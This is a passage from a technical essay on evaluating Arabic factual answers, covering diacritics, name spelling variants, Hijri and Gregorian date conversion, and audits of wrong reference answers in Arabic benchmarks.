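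Even so, Eltanbouly and Rashwani attribute most of the errors to confusion between words that differ only in their diacritics, or between similar phrases. When asked for the word class of راز, both Fanar and ALLaM answered that rāza is a transitive verb, but the correct answer is that rāz is a noun. Fanar's average score on word-class questions was 72.2%, its lowest for any question type, compared with more than 90% on questions about the source of a quotation. In another case, Fanar had the correct entry in its prompt but suggested that the question might contain a typing error, tried other vowels for the word, and briefly switched to Chinese.

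One example of the second kind of confusion is سخاوة (sakhāwa), which in the quoted saying describes taking money with a willing spirit. ALLaM instead explained a longer phrase that contains the word and means turning away from something. Handling the vowels differently would not have prevented this mistake. Eltanbouly and Rashwani also blame some errors on ambiguous dictionary entries. They give examples but don't count the errors from each cause.

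These failures come from the models that answered the questions and don't show that the judge made the same mistakes. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a stronger model, and its scores agreed closely with a human evaluator's overall. But the study doesn't report agreement separately for word-class questions, where a judge would be most likely to misread a vowel. A judge for such questions needs the original marks in the question, the reference answer and the response. Without them, it can't distinguish a question about rāz from one about rāza.

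A non-exhaustive search found no study that changes only the diacritics or spelling of an answer and measures how often an LLM judge's verdict changes. Such a test would take few resources to run. Replacing القاهرة (Cairo) with the variant spelling القاهره should never change the verdict, but replacing عَمّان (Amman) with عُمان (Oman) should change it when the correct answer is the capital of Jordan.

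## Names and transliteration

According to Wei and colleagues, names of people and places make up 34.0% of the answers in SimpleQA, slightly more than dates. Names are hard to grade in Arabic because one person's name can have many correct spellings, yet the names of two different people can differ by a single letter. A scorer that allows small spelling differences will therefore sometimes accept the wrong person's name.

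### Foreign names in Arabic letters

The standard Arabic alphabet has no letters for p, v or the hard g in "Margo". Writers usually replace p with ب (b) and v with ف (f), so Putin becomes بوتين (Būtīn). For g they choose between ج, غ and ق, depending partly on dialect. Egyptians, for instance, pronounce ج as a hard g.

Hassanat and Altarawneh (2015), in *Rule- and dictionary-based solution for variations in written Arabic names*, studied the first names of 9.9 million living and dead citizens of Jordan. Margo was written as مارغو in 26 cases, مارقو in 21 and مارجو in 19. If any one of these were the reference answer, exact match would reject most of the people's own spellings. They also link nine spellings of Elizabeth, which differ in their vowels and in whether the "th" is written as ث (th) or ت (t).

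Vowels multiply the possibilities. A writer can represent a short foreign vowel with a long-vowel letter or leave it out. For "Alfred Nobel", the writer decides whether to use the letter ya for the "e" in each word, and whether to put a hamza on the first alef. That gives eight spellings. This invented example shows the four with a hamza, plus a wrong answer, scored against ألفريد نوبل:

| Response | Transliteration | Correct? | Token F1 |
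|---|---|---|---|
| ألفريد نوبل | Alfrīd Nūbil | Yes | 1 |
| ألفرد نوبل | Alfrid Nūbil | Yes | 0.5 |
| ألفريد نوبيل | Alfrīd Nūbīl | Yes | 0.5 |
| ألفرد نوبيل | Alfrid Nūbīl | Yes | 0 |
| ألفريد هيتشكوك | Alfrīd Hītshkūk (Alfred Hitchcock) | No | 0.5 |

Letter folding corrects for a missing hamza but not a missing ya. As a result, when the right answer is Alfred Nobel, the wrong answer "Alfred Hitchcock" scores as high as two correct spellings of Nobel's name and higher than a third correct spelling.

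### Arabic names

Arabic names also vary in spelling. Of the 17,992 distinct spellings in Hassanat and Altarawneh's cleaned data, 64% had at least one alternative. Some alternatives differ only in a vowel letter, such as داود and داوود (both Dāwūd, "David"). Others differ in whether a compound name contains a space. Jordan's records contain عطا الله (ʿAṭā Allāh, "gift of God") 4,827 times with a space and 1,284 times without one. The joined form matches neither word of the separated form, so its F1 against that form is 0.

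*A Hybrid Algorithm for Matching Arabic Names* (El-Shishtawy, 2013) handles compound names by removing the space from both names before comparing them. It also removes titles such as د. ("Dr"). The list of titles to remove needs care, because السيد (al-Sayyid) is both the ordinary word for "Mr" and a personal name. As a name, it accounts for 1.54% of all name parts in the paper's sample of 8,140 Egyptian university staff.

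Many Arabic full names consist of a person's own name followed by the father's and grandfather's names, sometimes with بن (bin, "son of") in between. People often leave out some of these parts, especially in the middle. El-Shishtawy gives the example of the former Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak, whose first name, Muhammad, many people don't know. If the reference answer is حسني مبارك (Ḥusnī Mubārak), the fuller name محمد حسني مبارك (Muḥammad Ḥusnī Mubārak) has an F1 of 0.8. But so does جمال حسني مبارك (Jamāl Ḥusnī Mubārak), the name of his son Gamal. A scorer that searches for the reference answer inside the response would accept both, because the son's full name contains the father's.

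Grammar also changes the spelling of some names. أبو (abū, "father of") begins many Arabic names, and its last letter depends on its role in the sentence. Abu Bakr, who became caliph in 632, is أبو بكر (Abū Bakr) as the subject, أبا بكر (Abā Bakr) as the object and أبي بكر (Abī Bakr) after a preposition. A model is therefore correct to write that the caliphate passed إلى أبي بكر (ilā Abī Bakr, "to Abu Bakr"). Even if a program extracts only the name, the F1 of أبي بكر against أبو بكر is 0.5, the same as for أبو عبيدة (Abū ʿUbayda), a different man. Removing diacritics doesn't help, because these endings are full letters. A scorer can treat the three forms as equal when another name follows, but not everywhere, since أبي by itself usually means "my father".

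### Why edit distance fails

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. A common similarity score based on it is:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

A scorer could accept any name above a chosen threshold. These invented comparisons, which include the Mubarak example, show why no threshold would work for Arabic:

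| Names compared | Same person? | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| محمود عبد العزيز حسن / محمد عبد العزيز حسن | No | 1 | 95% |
| ألفريد نوبل / ألفرد نوبيل | Yes | 2 | 82% |
| مارغو / مارجو | Yes | 1 | 80% |
| حسن / حسين | No | 1 | 75% |
| حسني مبارك / محمد حسني مبارك | Yes | 5 | 67% |
| حسني مبارك / جمال حسني مبارك | No | 5 | 67% |

The names in the top row are Maḥmūd ʿAbd al-ʿAzīz Ḥasan and Muḥammad ʿAbd al-ʿAzīz Ḥasan, who could be brothers. They differ by one edit, and the longer name has 20 characters including spaces, so the two are 95% similar. El-Shishtawy uses the same calculation to warn against plain edit distance. A similarity threshold high enough to separate these men would reject every correct variant in the table. The pair isn't unusual, since محمد (Muḥammad) makes up 11.38% of the name parts in his sample and محمود (Maḥmūd) 2.39%.

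El-Shishtawy's alternative compares whole words, and makes some differences cost less than others. Changes to a first or last name cost more than changes in the middle, and common names cost less than rare ones. With his settings, the cost of leaving out a middle name is:

cost = 0.7 × (1 − frequency of the name / frequency of the most common name)

Leaving Mohamed out of "Hamed Mohamed Fawzy Ibrahim" carries no penalty because it is the most common name, so the similarity stays at 100%. Leaving out Fawzy carries a penalty of almost 0.7, which, averaged over the four words, reduces the similarity to about 83%. The same weighting distinguishes Hosni Mubarak from his son Gamal, because Muhammad is a common name and Gamal is not.

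To test the method, El-Shishtawy damaged 300 of the staff names in each of six ways and looked for the original among all 8,140:

| Damage | Plain edit distance | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|
| One letter deleted | 100% | 95.7% |
| Two letters deleted | 100% | 90.7% |
| First name missing | 90.7% | 87.0% |
| Second name missing | 67.7% | 99.7% |
| Third name missing | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Second and third names missing | 16.0% | 80.3% |

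Edit distance worked perfectly when letters were missing but poorly when whole names were missing. However, this task is easier than grading, because the right person was always on the list and only had to rank first, whereas a grader has to reject a wrong name even when no better candidate is available. The printed formula also gives no penalty for replacing محمد with any other name, if محمد is in the first of the two names compared. It would therefore treat محمد عبد العزيز حسن as a perfect match for محمود عبد العزيز حسن, the error El-Shishtawy set out to prevent.

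### Rules, dictionaries and alias lists

Hassanat and Altarawneh built a dictionary of name variants. Their program first found names that differed by one edit, or by two if the difference was an added article, then kept the pairs that fitted a rule about how Arabic spelling varies. One rule covers a vowel letter that some writers add and others omit. It correctly linked داود with داوود, but it also linked حسن (Ḥasan) with حسين (Ḥusayn), which are different names. The researchers removed this pair by hand. A general rule can't distinguish the two cases, because both add one vowel letter.

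Hassanat and Altarawneh report that the program wrongly accepted at least 7% of alternatives and wrongly rejected at least 7.9%, but neither figure is a reliable error rate. The 7% corresponds to the 804 fewer names that had one or two alternatives after manual editing. But a name also leaves that group when an editor gives it a third alternative, and the number of names with three or more rose by 907. The editing is better evidence of the difficulty, because it took more than 500 hours and, they say, still did not guarantee that the dictionary was correct.

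A dictionary of first names also lacks most foreign surnames. Transliteration rules can handle unlisted names. Pouliquen, Steinberger and colleagues used them in *Multilingual person name recognition and transliteration* (2006) to match Arabic spellings to a database of about 68,000 people in the news. Their program replaced Arabic letters with Latin ones, simplified both spellings, and compared short sequences of letters, partly with the vowels removed. For example, it turned كوندوليزا رايس (Condoleezza Rice) into "konduliza rais". Without vowels, this had a similarity of 0.875 to the simplified form of her English name.

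In a test on 30 names from Arabic news, the program matched 25 correctly, chose the wrong person for three and found no match for two. With so few names, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide (about 66% to 93%), and the published examples are mostly Western public figures. The program found no match for the Sudanese politician John Garang because the newspaper had spelled his surname قرنق, with ق for both g sounds, which the program read as "Qrnq". It also wrongly matched John McCain with Jean Makoun.

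The test is now mainly of historical interest, but the way the team divided work between the system and a person is still useful. For new names, the system merged very similar spellings automatically and asked a person to confirm those between 80% and 95% similar. Even so, the researchers warned that it might confuse Mariana Gonzalez, a fencer, with Mariano Gonzalez, a footballer.

Alias lists suit grading better than either approach because each list applies to only one question. A developer can accept محمد حسني مبارك for Egypt's former president without making محمد optional in every other answer. An alias list can also include titles, stage names and full names, which spelling rules can't predict. The judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) includes an alias list and also tells the judge to accept equivalent names and spellings.

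Alias lists can still be incomplete. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found gaps in its answer lists when many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing. The same method would work for Arabic names. A program could generate likely spellings and collect the answers that the scorer rejects most often, and an Arabic reader could add the valid ones to the list. The reader is necessary because a frequently rejected answer may be a common mistake.

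### Answers in Latin letters

A model may also answer an Arabic question with a name in Latin letters. This can be the English name ("Cairo") or Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic with Latin letters and digits, such as 3 for ع and 7 for ح. Arabizi answers are likely to become more common as developers train models on it. In *Jais 3*, Arabizi makes up about 16% of the training text for the stage that adapts an existing model to Arabic.

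An Arabic reference answer doesn't match a name written in Latin script, so a string scorer needs separate aliases for the Latin spellings, and a name can have many. Pouliquen and colleagues cite forty Latin spellings of سليمان (Sulaymān). *A tool set for the quick and efficient exploration* (2006) reports more than sixty variants of some names in a single year of news.

Arabizi has no standard spelling. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of 69 spellings of إن شاء الله (in shāʾ Allāh, "God willing") in Algerian comments. The paper's own survey of 189 Arabic speakers found that speakers of different dialects write ج, غ and ق differently. Arabizi can also be ambiguous. For example, "matar" may stand for مطار (maṭār, "airport") or مطر (maṭar, "rain"). But Latin letters sometimes remove an ambiguity, such as the one between Amman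 and Oman.

*AraTable* (Alshaikh, Alghanmi and Jeawak, 2025) tested models on 615 questions about Arabic tables. Under its rules, the names of universities, cities and streets must be in Arabic, but numbers and yes-or-no answers may be in another language. The researchers had noticed that Jais 70B sometimes switched to English in the middle of an answer, especially for names. They thought this could mean that the model hadn't relied only on the table.

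The language of an answer is weak evidence about where it came from. A model can read القاهرة in a table and translate it as "Cairo", or remember the answer from training and write it in Arabic. The rule also refers to the language and not the script, so it is unclear whether "al-Qahira", the Arabic name in Latin letters, would pass. Under the same rules, graders should ignore minor spelling mistakes. If a table lists both a محمد and a محمود, a grader who ignores one letter could mark an answer from the wrong row as correct.

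LLM judges may penalise a change of language even without instructions to do so. In *ArabLegalEval*, Hijazi, AlHarbi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rate answers about Saudi law from 0 to 5 for similarity to a reference answer. They noticed that judges gave lower scores to answers in a different language from the reference, even when the content was correct, but they don't report how much lower. To avoid this, they told the models to answer in Arabic, which works only if the models do so. The observation concerns whole answers, so a single English name inside an Arabic sentence might have less effect.

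One reason to treat script as part of correctness is that an answer has to be useful to the person who asked. Someone who asks a question in Arabic may not read Latin letters, and even a fluent reader may have to guess which Arabic word an Arabizi spelling represents. Requiring Arabic script also makes grading easier, because the list of acceptable spellings is shorter.

A correct name is still correct when it's written in the Latin alphabet. For a foreign name, the Latin spelling may even be more precise, since "Alfred Nobel" has one usual spelling in English and at least eight possible ones in Arabic. A benchmark that rejects Latin names will also underestimate a bilingual model's factual knowledge, and a reader of the score can't tell whether the model gave the wrong name or the right name in Latin letters.

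How useful Arabizi is also depends on the reader. Of the 33 Egyptians who answered Keleg and colleagues' question about it, 22 considered it useful only in limited contexts and six said nobody should ever use it. Four Tunisians said it was the only way they typed Arabic. The participants were volunteers, so their answers don't represent their countries, but they show that no single rule would suit every user.

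The objections to Latin letters are about communication, so it is better to give each answer two labels, one for whether the fact is right and one for whether the response is in the language and script the user asked for. A developer of an Arabic product can require both, and a researcher measuring knowledge can use only the factual label. Alansari and Luqman already record code-switching separately from factual errors.

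### Testing judges on near-identical names

Many grading prompts tell judges to be lenient about names. One in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) says not to punish a typo if the name is clearly the same, and accepts "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung". A similar prompt in *MEMENTO* (2026) allows very minor spelling differences in the name of any entity. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) uses a model to find invented content in answers. Its prompt assigns a low hallucination score when a name in the answer differs from the one in the question by very few characters and is probably a typo.

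These rules are reasonable for unusual names, where a small difference is probably a slip. In Arabic, however, a small difference often produces another common name. A judge that accounts for this can still apply the rules correctly, since they only cover cases where the name is clearly the same. But an instruction to ignore typos could make the judge accept محمود for محمد when it would otherwise have rejected it.

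A test set could measure this directly. Each question would have two responses, one with another form of the right name and one with a similar name that belongs to someone else. These are invented examples:

| Question | Reference answer | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which grandson of the Prophet Muhammad died at Karbala? | الحسين (al-Ḥusayn) | حسين (Ḥusayn) | الحسن (al-Ḥasan), his brother |
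| Who became caliph in 632? | أبو بكر (Abū Bakr) | أبي بكر (Abī Bakr), after a preposition | أبو بكرة (Abū Bakra), another companion of the Prophet |
| Who was president of Egypt in 1990? | حسني مبارك (Hosni Mubarak) | محمد حسني مبارك (with his first name) | جمال حسني مبارك (Gamal Mubarak), his son |
| Who painted *Olympia*? | مانيه (Manet) | ماني (Manet, with a different ending) | مونيه (Monet), another French painter |

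In every row, the wrong name needs no more edits than the right one to match the reference answer, so a judge can't succeed by measuring spelling distance. The wrong names should belong to real people whom a model might plausibly confuse with the right ones. Otherwise even Arabic readers may disagree about whether a response is a typo or a wrong answer. Two readers should label all the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developers should drop any pair on which the readers disagree.

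A judge should get credit for a pair only if it accepts the right name and rejects the wrong one. A judge that accepts everything would then score 0% instead of 50%, and random guessing would score 25%. Evaluations should also report the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately. With 200 pairs, a judge that accepted 10 of the wrong names would have a false acceptance rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. Running the same pairs with and without the typo instruction would show how much of the error comes from that instruction. Repeating the test with the names in Latin letters would measure the effect that Hijazi and colleagues noticed.

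A limited search found no published error rates for current judges on pairs of near-identical names, although some may exist. High overall agreement with people wouldn't show that a judge can tell such names apart, because they may be rare among a benchmark's wrong answers. If 2% of the responses gave a wrong but near-identical name and the judge accepted them all, its overall agreement would fall by only two percentage points.

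## Hijri and Gregorian dates, month names and digits

Dates make up almost a third of the answers in SimpleQA. In Arabic, a correct date can use either of two calendars, any of several names for the same month, and either of two sets of digits. For example, the historian Ibn Khaldun was born in Tunis in 1332, but an Arabic biography may give the Hijri year, 732. Comparing strings won't match the two years, and a language model has to do some arithmetic to match them.

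### How the Hijri calendar works

The Hijri calendar counts years from the Prophet Muhammad's emigration from Mecca to Medina in 622. It has twelve lunar months of 29 or 30 days, so its year has 354 or 355 days, about 11 fewer than the Gregorian year. Writers mark a Hijri year with هـ ("AH" in English) and a Gregorian year with م ("CE"). Most Arab countries use the Gregorian calendar for everyday business and the Hijri calendar for religion, so Hijri dates are most likely to appear in answers about Islamic history, festivals and Saudi official documents.

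Traditionally, a Hijri month begins when somebody sees the new crescent moon after sunset. Its first day can therefore differ between countries, and nobody knows it for certain in advance. Saudi Arabia's Umm al-Qura calendar replaces the sighting with an astronomical calculation for Mecca. The tabular calendar, which medieval astronomers devised, is simpler. Its months alternate between 30 and 29 days, and 11 years in every 30 have an extra day. Many online converters use the tabular calendar.

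These methods can give dates a day apart. Ramadan 1439 began on 16 May 2018 in the Umm al-Qura calendar, but the Saudi authorities announced 17 May as the first day. Their announced date differed from the calculated one for five of the 25 Ramadans from 1422 to 1446 AH. Converters can also give different dates. 1439 AH began on 21 September 2017 in the Umm al-Qura calendar and on 22 September in the tabular one.

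Historical dates are less certain. *Supernova SN 1006 in two historic Yemeni reports* (2015), which converts the Hijri dates in both reports, notes that the calculated calendar can differ by up to two days from the one people used. A Hijri day also begins at sunset, so each Hijri date covers parts of two Gregorian dates.

### Converting a year

This formula gives the approximate start of a Hijri year:

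Gregorian year ≈ 0.970224 × Hijri year + 621.57

The first number is the average length of twelve lunar months (354.367 days) divided by the average Gregorian year (365.2425 days). The second makes year 1 begin at 622.54, in mid-July 622. Published versions differ slightly. The encyclopaedia article *Hijri year* uses 0.970229 and 621.5643, which changes the result for Ibn Khaldun's birth year by less than a day. The Emirates Natural History Group's *The Muslim and Christian Calendars* (1979) uses 0.970203 because it converts to the older Julian calendar, whose average year is slightly longer.

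For the year of Ibn Khaldun's birth, the formula gives:

0.970224 × 732 + 621.57 ≈ 1331.77

The year 732 AH began in early October 1331. It lasted about 0.97 of a Gregorian year, so it ended at about 1332.74, in late September 1332. A program that drops the decimals from the start date would convert 732 to 1331, and one that rounds the start date would convert it to 1332. Neither conversion is safe when only the Hijri year is known, because 732 AH covers parts of both Gregorian years.

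In the tabular calendar, the Hijri year 732 runs from 4 October 1331 to 21 September 1332. Of its 354 days, 89 fall in 1331 and 265 in 1332. If we knew only that Ibn Khaldun was born in 732, 1332 would be the better guess for the Gregorian year, with a probability of about 75%. His biographers can be more exact because they know he was born on 1 Ramadan 732, which is 27 May 1332.

These exact dates are in the Julian calendar, which historians normally use for dates before the Gregorian reform of 1582. Many programs, including Python's standard date functions, instead extend the Gregorian calendar backwards, which makes dates in 1332 eight days later. They would convert 1 Ramadan 732 to 4 June 1332. If the reference answer were 27 May, a grader comparing the two dates would reject a correct response, even if it allowed one or two days for moon sighting.

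A Hijri year usually covers parts of two Gregorian years. It fits inside one only if it begins in the first days of January, which happens about once every 33 years. Naguib Mahfouz was born in one such year, 1329 AH, which ran from 2 January to 21 December 1911.

### Month names and digits

Hijri months have much the same names throughout the Arab world, but the names of Gregorian months depend on the region:

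| Month | Egypt and the Gulf | Levant and Iraq | Algeria and Tunisia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | يناير (yanāyir) | كانون الثاني (kānūn al-thānī) | جانفي (jānfī) | يناير (yanāyir) |
| May | مايو (māyū) | أيار (ayyār) | ماي (māy) | ماي (māy) |
| July | يوليو (yūlyū) | تموز (tammūz) | جويلية (juwīliya) | يوليوز (yūlyūz) |
| August | أغسطس (aghusṭus) | آب (āb) | أوت (ūt) | غشت (ghusht) |
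| December | ديسمبر (dīsambir) | كانون الأول (kānūn al-awwal) | ديسمبر (dīsambir) | دجنبر (dujanbir) |

Token F1 handles these names badly. The Levantine names for January and December share the word كانون, so F1 gives them 0.5 although they are different months. It gives 0 to يناير and كانون الثاني, which both mean January. Edit distance has a similar problem with يونيو (yūnyū, "June") and يوليو (yūlyū, "July"), which differ by only one letter.

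Months are still much easier to handle than personal names, because each calendar has only twelve. A program can use a table of a few dozen entries to convert each name to a number, then compare the numbers. The table needs the Hijri months too, since ربيع الثاني (rabīʿ al-thānī) and ربيع الآخر (rabīʿ al-ākhir) are both names for the fourth month, while ربيع الأول (rabīʿ al-awwal) is the third.

Digits are simpler still, because a normaliser only has to convert them all to one set. It should handle Persian digits too, since a computer stores ۷۳۲ and ٧٣٢ as different characters although they look the same. But a model may write a year in words, especially if it is quoting a medieval historian. Medieval historians put the units first, so 732 becomes اثنتين وثلاثين وسبعمائة (ithnatayn wa-thalāthīn wa-sabʿimiʾa, "two and thirty and seven hundred").

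The same month number can refer to a Hijri or a Gregorian month. Arabic dates usually give the day, then the month, then the year, so 1/9 can mean 1 Ramadan in the Hijri calendar or 1 September in the Gregorian.

### A rule for grading dates

After converting digits and month names, a program could grade a date in five steps:

1. Find the calendar of each date that the response offers as its answer, using the marker (هـ or م), the month name or the context.
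2. If the response and the reference answer use the same calendar, compare them directly.
3. Otherwise, convert both to intervals of days. Extend the Hijri interval at each end by one day for modern dates and two days for historical ones.
4. Accept the response if the intervals overlap and it is as precise as the question requires. "732 AH" can answer "In what year?" but not "On what date?"
5. Reject the response if any date it offers as the answer fails, and send it to a person if the calendar remains unclear.

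It can be hard to tell which calendar an answer uses. The Hijri marker هـ is the letter ه plus a tatweel, so a normaliser that removes tatweel leaves only ه. The program must either look for the marker before normalising or recognise both forms. The abbreviation ق.م means "BC", although it ends in م, the Gregorian marker. Answers about Iran may use the solar Hijri calendar, which has the same starting point as the lunar one but longer years. The Iranian revolution of February 1979 took place in 1357 in the solar calendar and 1399 in the lunar one.

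In this invented test, the question is في أي عام وُلد ابن خلدون؟ ("In what year was Ibn Khaldun born?"), and the reference answer is 1332م:

| Response | Meaning | Interval, with two days added at each end of Hijri dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ٧٣٢هـ | 732 AH | 2 October 1331 to 23 September 1332 | Accept |
| 1 رمضان 732هـ | 1 Ramadan 732 AH | 25 to 29 May 1332 | Accept |
| 732هـ الموافق 1334م | 732 AH, corresponding to 1334 CE | As in the first row for 732 AH; all of 1334 for 1334 CE | Reject |
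| 732 | 732, with no calendar | Unclear | Send to a person |

The third response has the right Hijri year but the wrong Gregorian equivalent. Under the SimpleQA definitions it is incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer. A lenient grader might accept it because half of it is right, but a reader who thinks in Gregorian years would get the wrong date. A grader can detect the error only if it is given both years. The extraction prompt in *BALSAM* keeps only the first of several answers, so it could reduce this response to 732هـ, which would pass.

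The fourth response is either the correct Hijri year or a Gregorian year six centuries too early. A person would probably assume it is the Hijri year, but some unmarked years are plausible in both calendars. For example, 1406 could be the Gregorian year in which Ibn Khaldun died or the Hijri year that covers parts of 1985 and 1986.

The rule is too lenient when the reference answer is only a year. It would also accept 733هـ for Ibn Khaldun's birth, because 733 AH began on 22 September 1332, but he was born almost four months earlier. A Gregorian year is longer than a Hijri year, so it always overlaps at least two of them, and at least one wrong Hijri year always passes. Storing the full date fixes this, even if the question asks only for the year. The program can then accept 732 and reject 733, because 27 May 1332 falls in 732 AH.

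### How well models convert dates

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests how well models convert dates between the Gregorian calendar and five others: the Islamic, Persian, Hebrew, Chinese lunar and Shaka (Indian national) calendars. Each question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for a nearby date, or the date of a festival such as Eid al-Fitr, in another. For example, a model might have to give the Gregorian date one day before 2 Safar 1483. Some questions ask for the date itself, and others ask whether a given date is right.

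A program filled in question templates and calculated the answers. Miao and colleagues set "today" to 1 July in every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, which produced 37,380 questions in English. They tested six models without tools and then compared them with other methods:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six models without tools | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 43.69% |
| OpenAI o1, a reasoning model | 59.29% |
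| GPT-4o with a date converter | 95.31% |

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better. Miao and colleagues break down the results by question type and direction of conversion but not by calendar, so accuracy on Islamic dates alone could be higher or lower than 34.5%. All six models did 4.0 to 17.5 percentage points worse when converting to the Gregorian calendar than from it. A judge that converts a Hijri response to compare it with a Gregorian reference answer is converting in this harder direction, but it could convert the reference answer instead.

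When given the converter, GPT-4o wrote a short program to call it and used the result to answer the question. The improvement is very large, but the same converter had produced the reference answers, so a wrong date from the converter would still be marked correct. The score of 95.31% shows that GPT-4o can use a converter properly, but the evaluation doesn't test whether the converter's dates match those in real use.

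The Islamic dates in *SPAN*'s examples match the tabular calendar. A model that gave the Umm al-Qura date for the Hijri new year of 1439 would be marked wrong for being a day out, although its answer would be correct in Saudi Arabia.

In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the Japanese calendar, which numbers years from the start of each emperor's era. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were nearly perfect at converting Gregorian years into Japanese ones. But all eleven models were better at recalling people's birth years in the Gregorian calendar, and some gave Gregorian years even after three examples with Japanese years.

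The same model could also give the correct birth year in one calendar but not in the other. Sasaki and colleagues tested this on people whose Japanese birth year a model had given correctly. Some of the models built for Japanese also gave the right Gregorian year for more than 80% of these people, but others did so for only about half. If models handle Hijri dates similarly, mismatched dates like "732 AH, corresponding to 1334 CE" could be fairly common. Hijri conversion should be harder, because the Hijri new year moves through the Gregorian calendar, while a Japanese year begins on 1 January except when a new era starts.

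### A calendar tool for answers, but not for grading

Developers can also leave the conversion to ordinary software. In *Fanar-Sadiq*, Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers questions about Islam in Arabic and English. A language model sorts each question into one of nine types, and questions about dates go to a calendar tool that follows fixed rules.

The tool uses keywords to identify whether the user wants today's Hijri date, a conversion in either direction, the date of an event, or a list of coming events. It converts dates with a library that implements the Umm al-Qura calendar and has a list of more than 20 events with their Hijri dates. If an event has already passed in the current Hijri year, the tool gives next year's date. The reply contains the Hijri date, the Gregorian date, the day of the week and a warning that local moon sighting may change the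 date. Arabic replies use Arabic-Indic digits, and English replies use Western ones.

Abbas and colleagues report benchmark scores for the whole system, so the scores don't show how accurate the calendar tool is. The tool can also help only if the system sends it the question. The system sorted 90.1% of 705 sampled real questions correctly, but only 3.6% of them (about 25) concerned the calendar, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how well it sorts date questions.

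In the same study, Abbas and colleagues graded the open answers with GPT-4.1, which had no calendar tool. Their prompt has no instructions about calendars and limits the verdict to a single letter. It has the same rule about significant figures as Bhatia and colleagues' prompt. A judge that applied this rule literally would reject ٧٣٢هـ (732 AH) where the reference answer is 1332.

The 34.5% in *SPAN* is not an estimate of how accurately a judge grades dates. A judge sees both dates and only has to decide whether they match, which may be easier than producing one. If the question asks for a year, a conversion error of a few days usually makes no difference. But a judge that replies with a single letter can't work through the conversion in its reply, whereas the models in *SPAN* typically wrote 150 to 300 tokens (pieces of words) per answer.

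The yes-or-no questions in *SPAN* are closest to a judge's task, because they ask whether a date in one calendar matches a given date in another. Average accuracy was 18.9 percentage points higher on these questions than on questions that asked for a date. However, the right answer was always yes, so they can't detect false acceptances, and neither can Fu and Liu's test.

Miao and colleagues checked GPT-4o as a judge of the answers in their own benchmark. It agreed with people on 1,232 of 1,260 answers (98%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. However, the questions were in English, and the reference answer was already in the calendar that the question asked for, so the judge only had to recognise the same date in a different format, without converting between calendars.

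A limited search found no study of how accurately judges grade Hijri dates against Gregorian reference answers. Developers can largely avoid the problem by storing each reference date in both calendars, as in "27 May 1332 (1 Ramadan 732 AH)". For an answer such as "732 AH, corresponding to 1334 CE", the judge can then compare each year with the stored year in the same calendar, without converting either.

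## Wrong, translated and incomplete reference answers

All the grading methods so far depend on a correct reference answer. The Jais team noticed that ArabicMMLU, a set of Arabic school and university exam questions, gives 15 as the reference answer to a question about the number of NATO members, although the alliance now has 32. Exact match and a judge that follows the reference will both accept 15 and reject 32. An Arabic reader may spot the mistake, but one who grades strictly by the reference will also mark 32 wrong and 15 right.

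Wrong reference answers lower the best models' scores the most. Suppose that 5% of the references are wrong and no model repeats the wrong answers. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly then scores about 85.5%, a loss of 4.5 points, while one that answers 40% correctly scores about 38%, a loss of 2 points.

### Two audits of Arabic benchmarks

For their QIMMA leaderboard, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) screened established Arabic benchmarks before testing any models. Two open language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every item 0 or 1 on each of ten criteria. If either model gave an item fewer than seven points, or if their scores differed significantly, native Arabic speakers reviewed it and made the final decision.

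Three of the criteria directly concern the reference answer, which must be readable and well formed, answer the question correctly and directly, and be factually correct or at least defensible. The others cover matters such as spelling, grammar and clarity. The models are instructed in the prompt not to penalise dialect, and to give the point for factual accuracy when uncertain.

This scoring is poorly suited to finding wrong answers. A clearly written question with the wrong reference might lose only the points for answering the question and for factual accuracy, and still get eight out of ten. Nobody would then review it unless the other model's score was very different. The screen should work better on broken items. Many of the faults that AlQadi and colleagues describe are of that kind, such as empty answer fields and answer numbers that point to nonexistent options, but they also found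 factually wrong answers.

*Jais 3* describes a second audit, which covered 15 benchmark sets. The team collected every item that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each item separately, and the team removed an item only if all three found a fault serious enough to prevent reliable grading. Arabic-speaking annotators reviewed a random sample of the removals.

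The two audits overlap on seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | QIMMA: dropped / checked | Jais 3: dropped / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | School and university exams | 436 / 14,163 (3.1%) | 765 / 14,455 (5.3%) |
| MizanQA | Moroccan law | 41 / 1,769 (2.3%) | – |
| PalmX | Islamic and general culture | 25 / 3,001 (0.8%) | 37 / 985 (3.8%) |
| MedAraBench | Medicine | 33 / 4,960 (0.7%) | 896 / 4,927 (18.2%) |
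| FannOrFlop | Poetry | 43 / 6,984 (0.6%) | 230 / 6,984 (3.3%), as multiple choice |
| ArabCulture | Everyday culture | 7 / 3,482 (0.2%) | 73 / 3,482 (2.1%) |
| GAT | Saudi aptitude test | 1 / 13,986 (under 0.1%) | 199 / 7,017 (2.8%), mathematics only |
| AraDiCE-Culture | Culture of six countries | 0 / 180 | 1 / 180 (0.6%) |
| Four other sets | Law, medicine, science, safety | 2 / 3,710 (0.1%) | – |

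QIMMA dropped 588 items in all, or 1.1%, and repaired only programming problems. It improved the Arabic instructions for 145 of the 164 problems in one set and 308 of the 378 in another, without changing the reference solutions.

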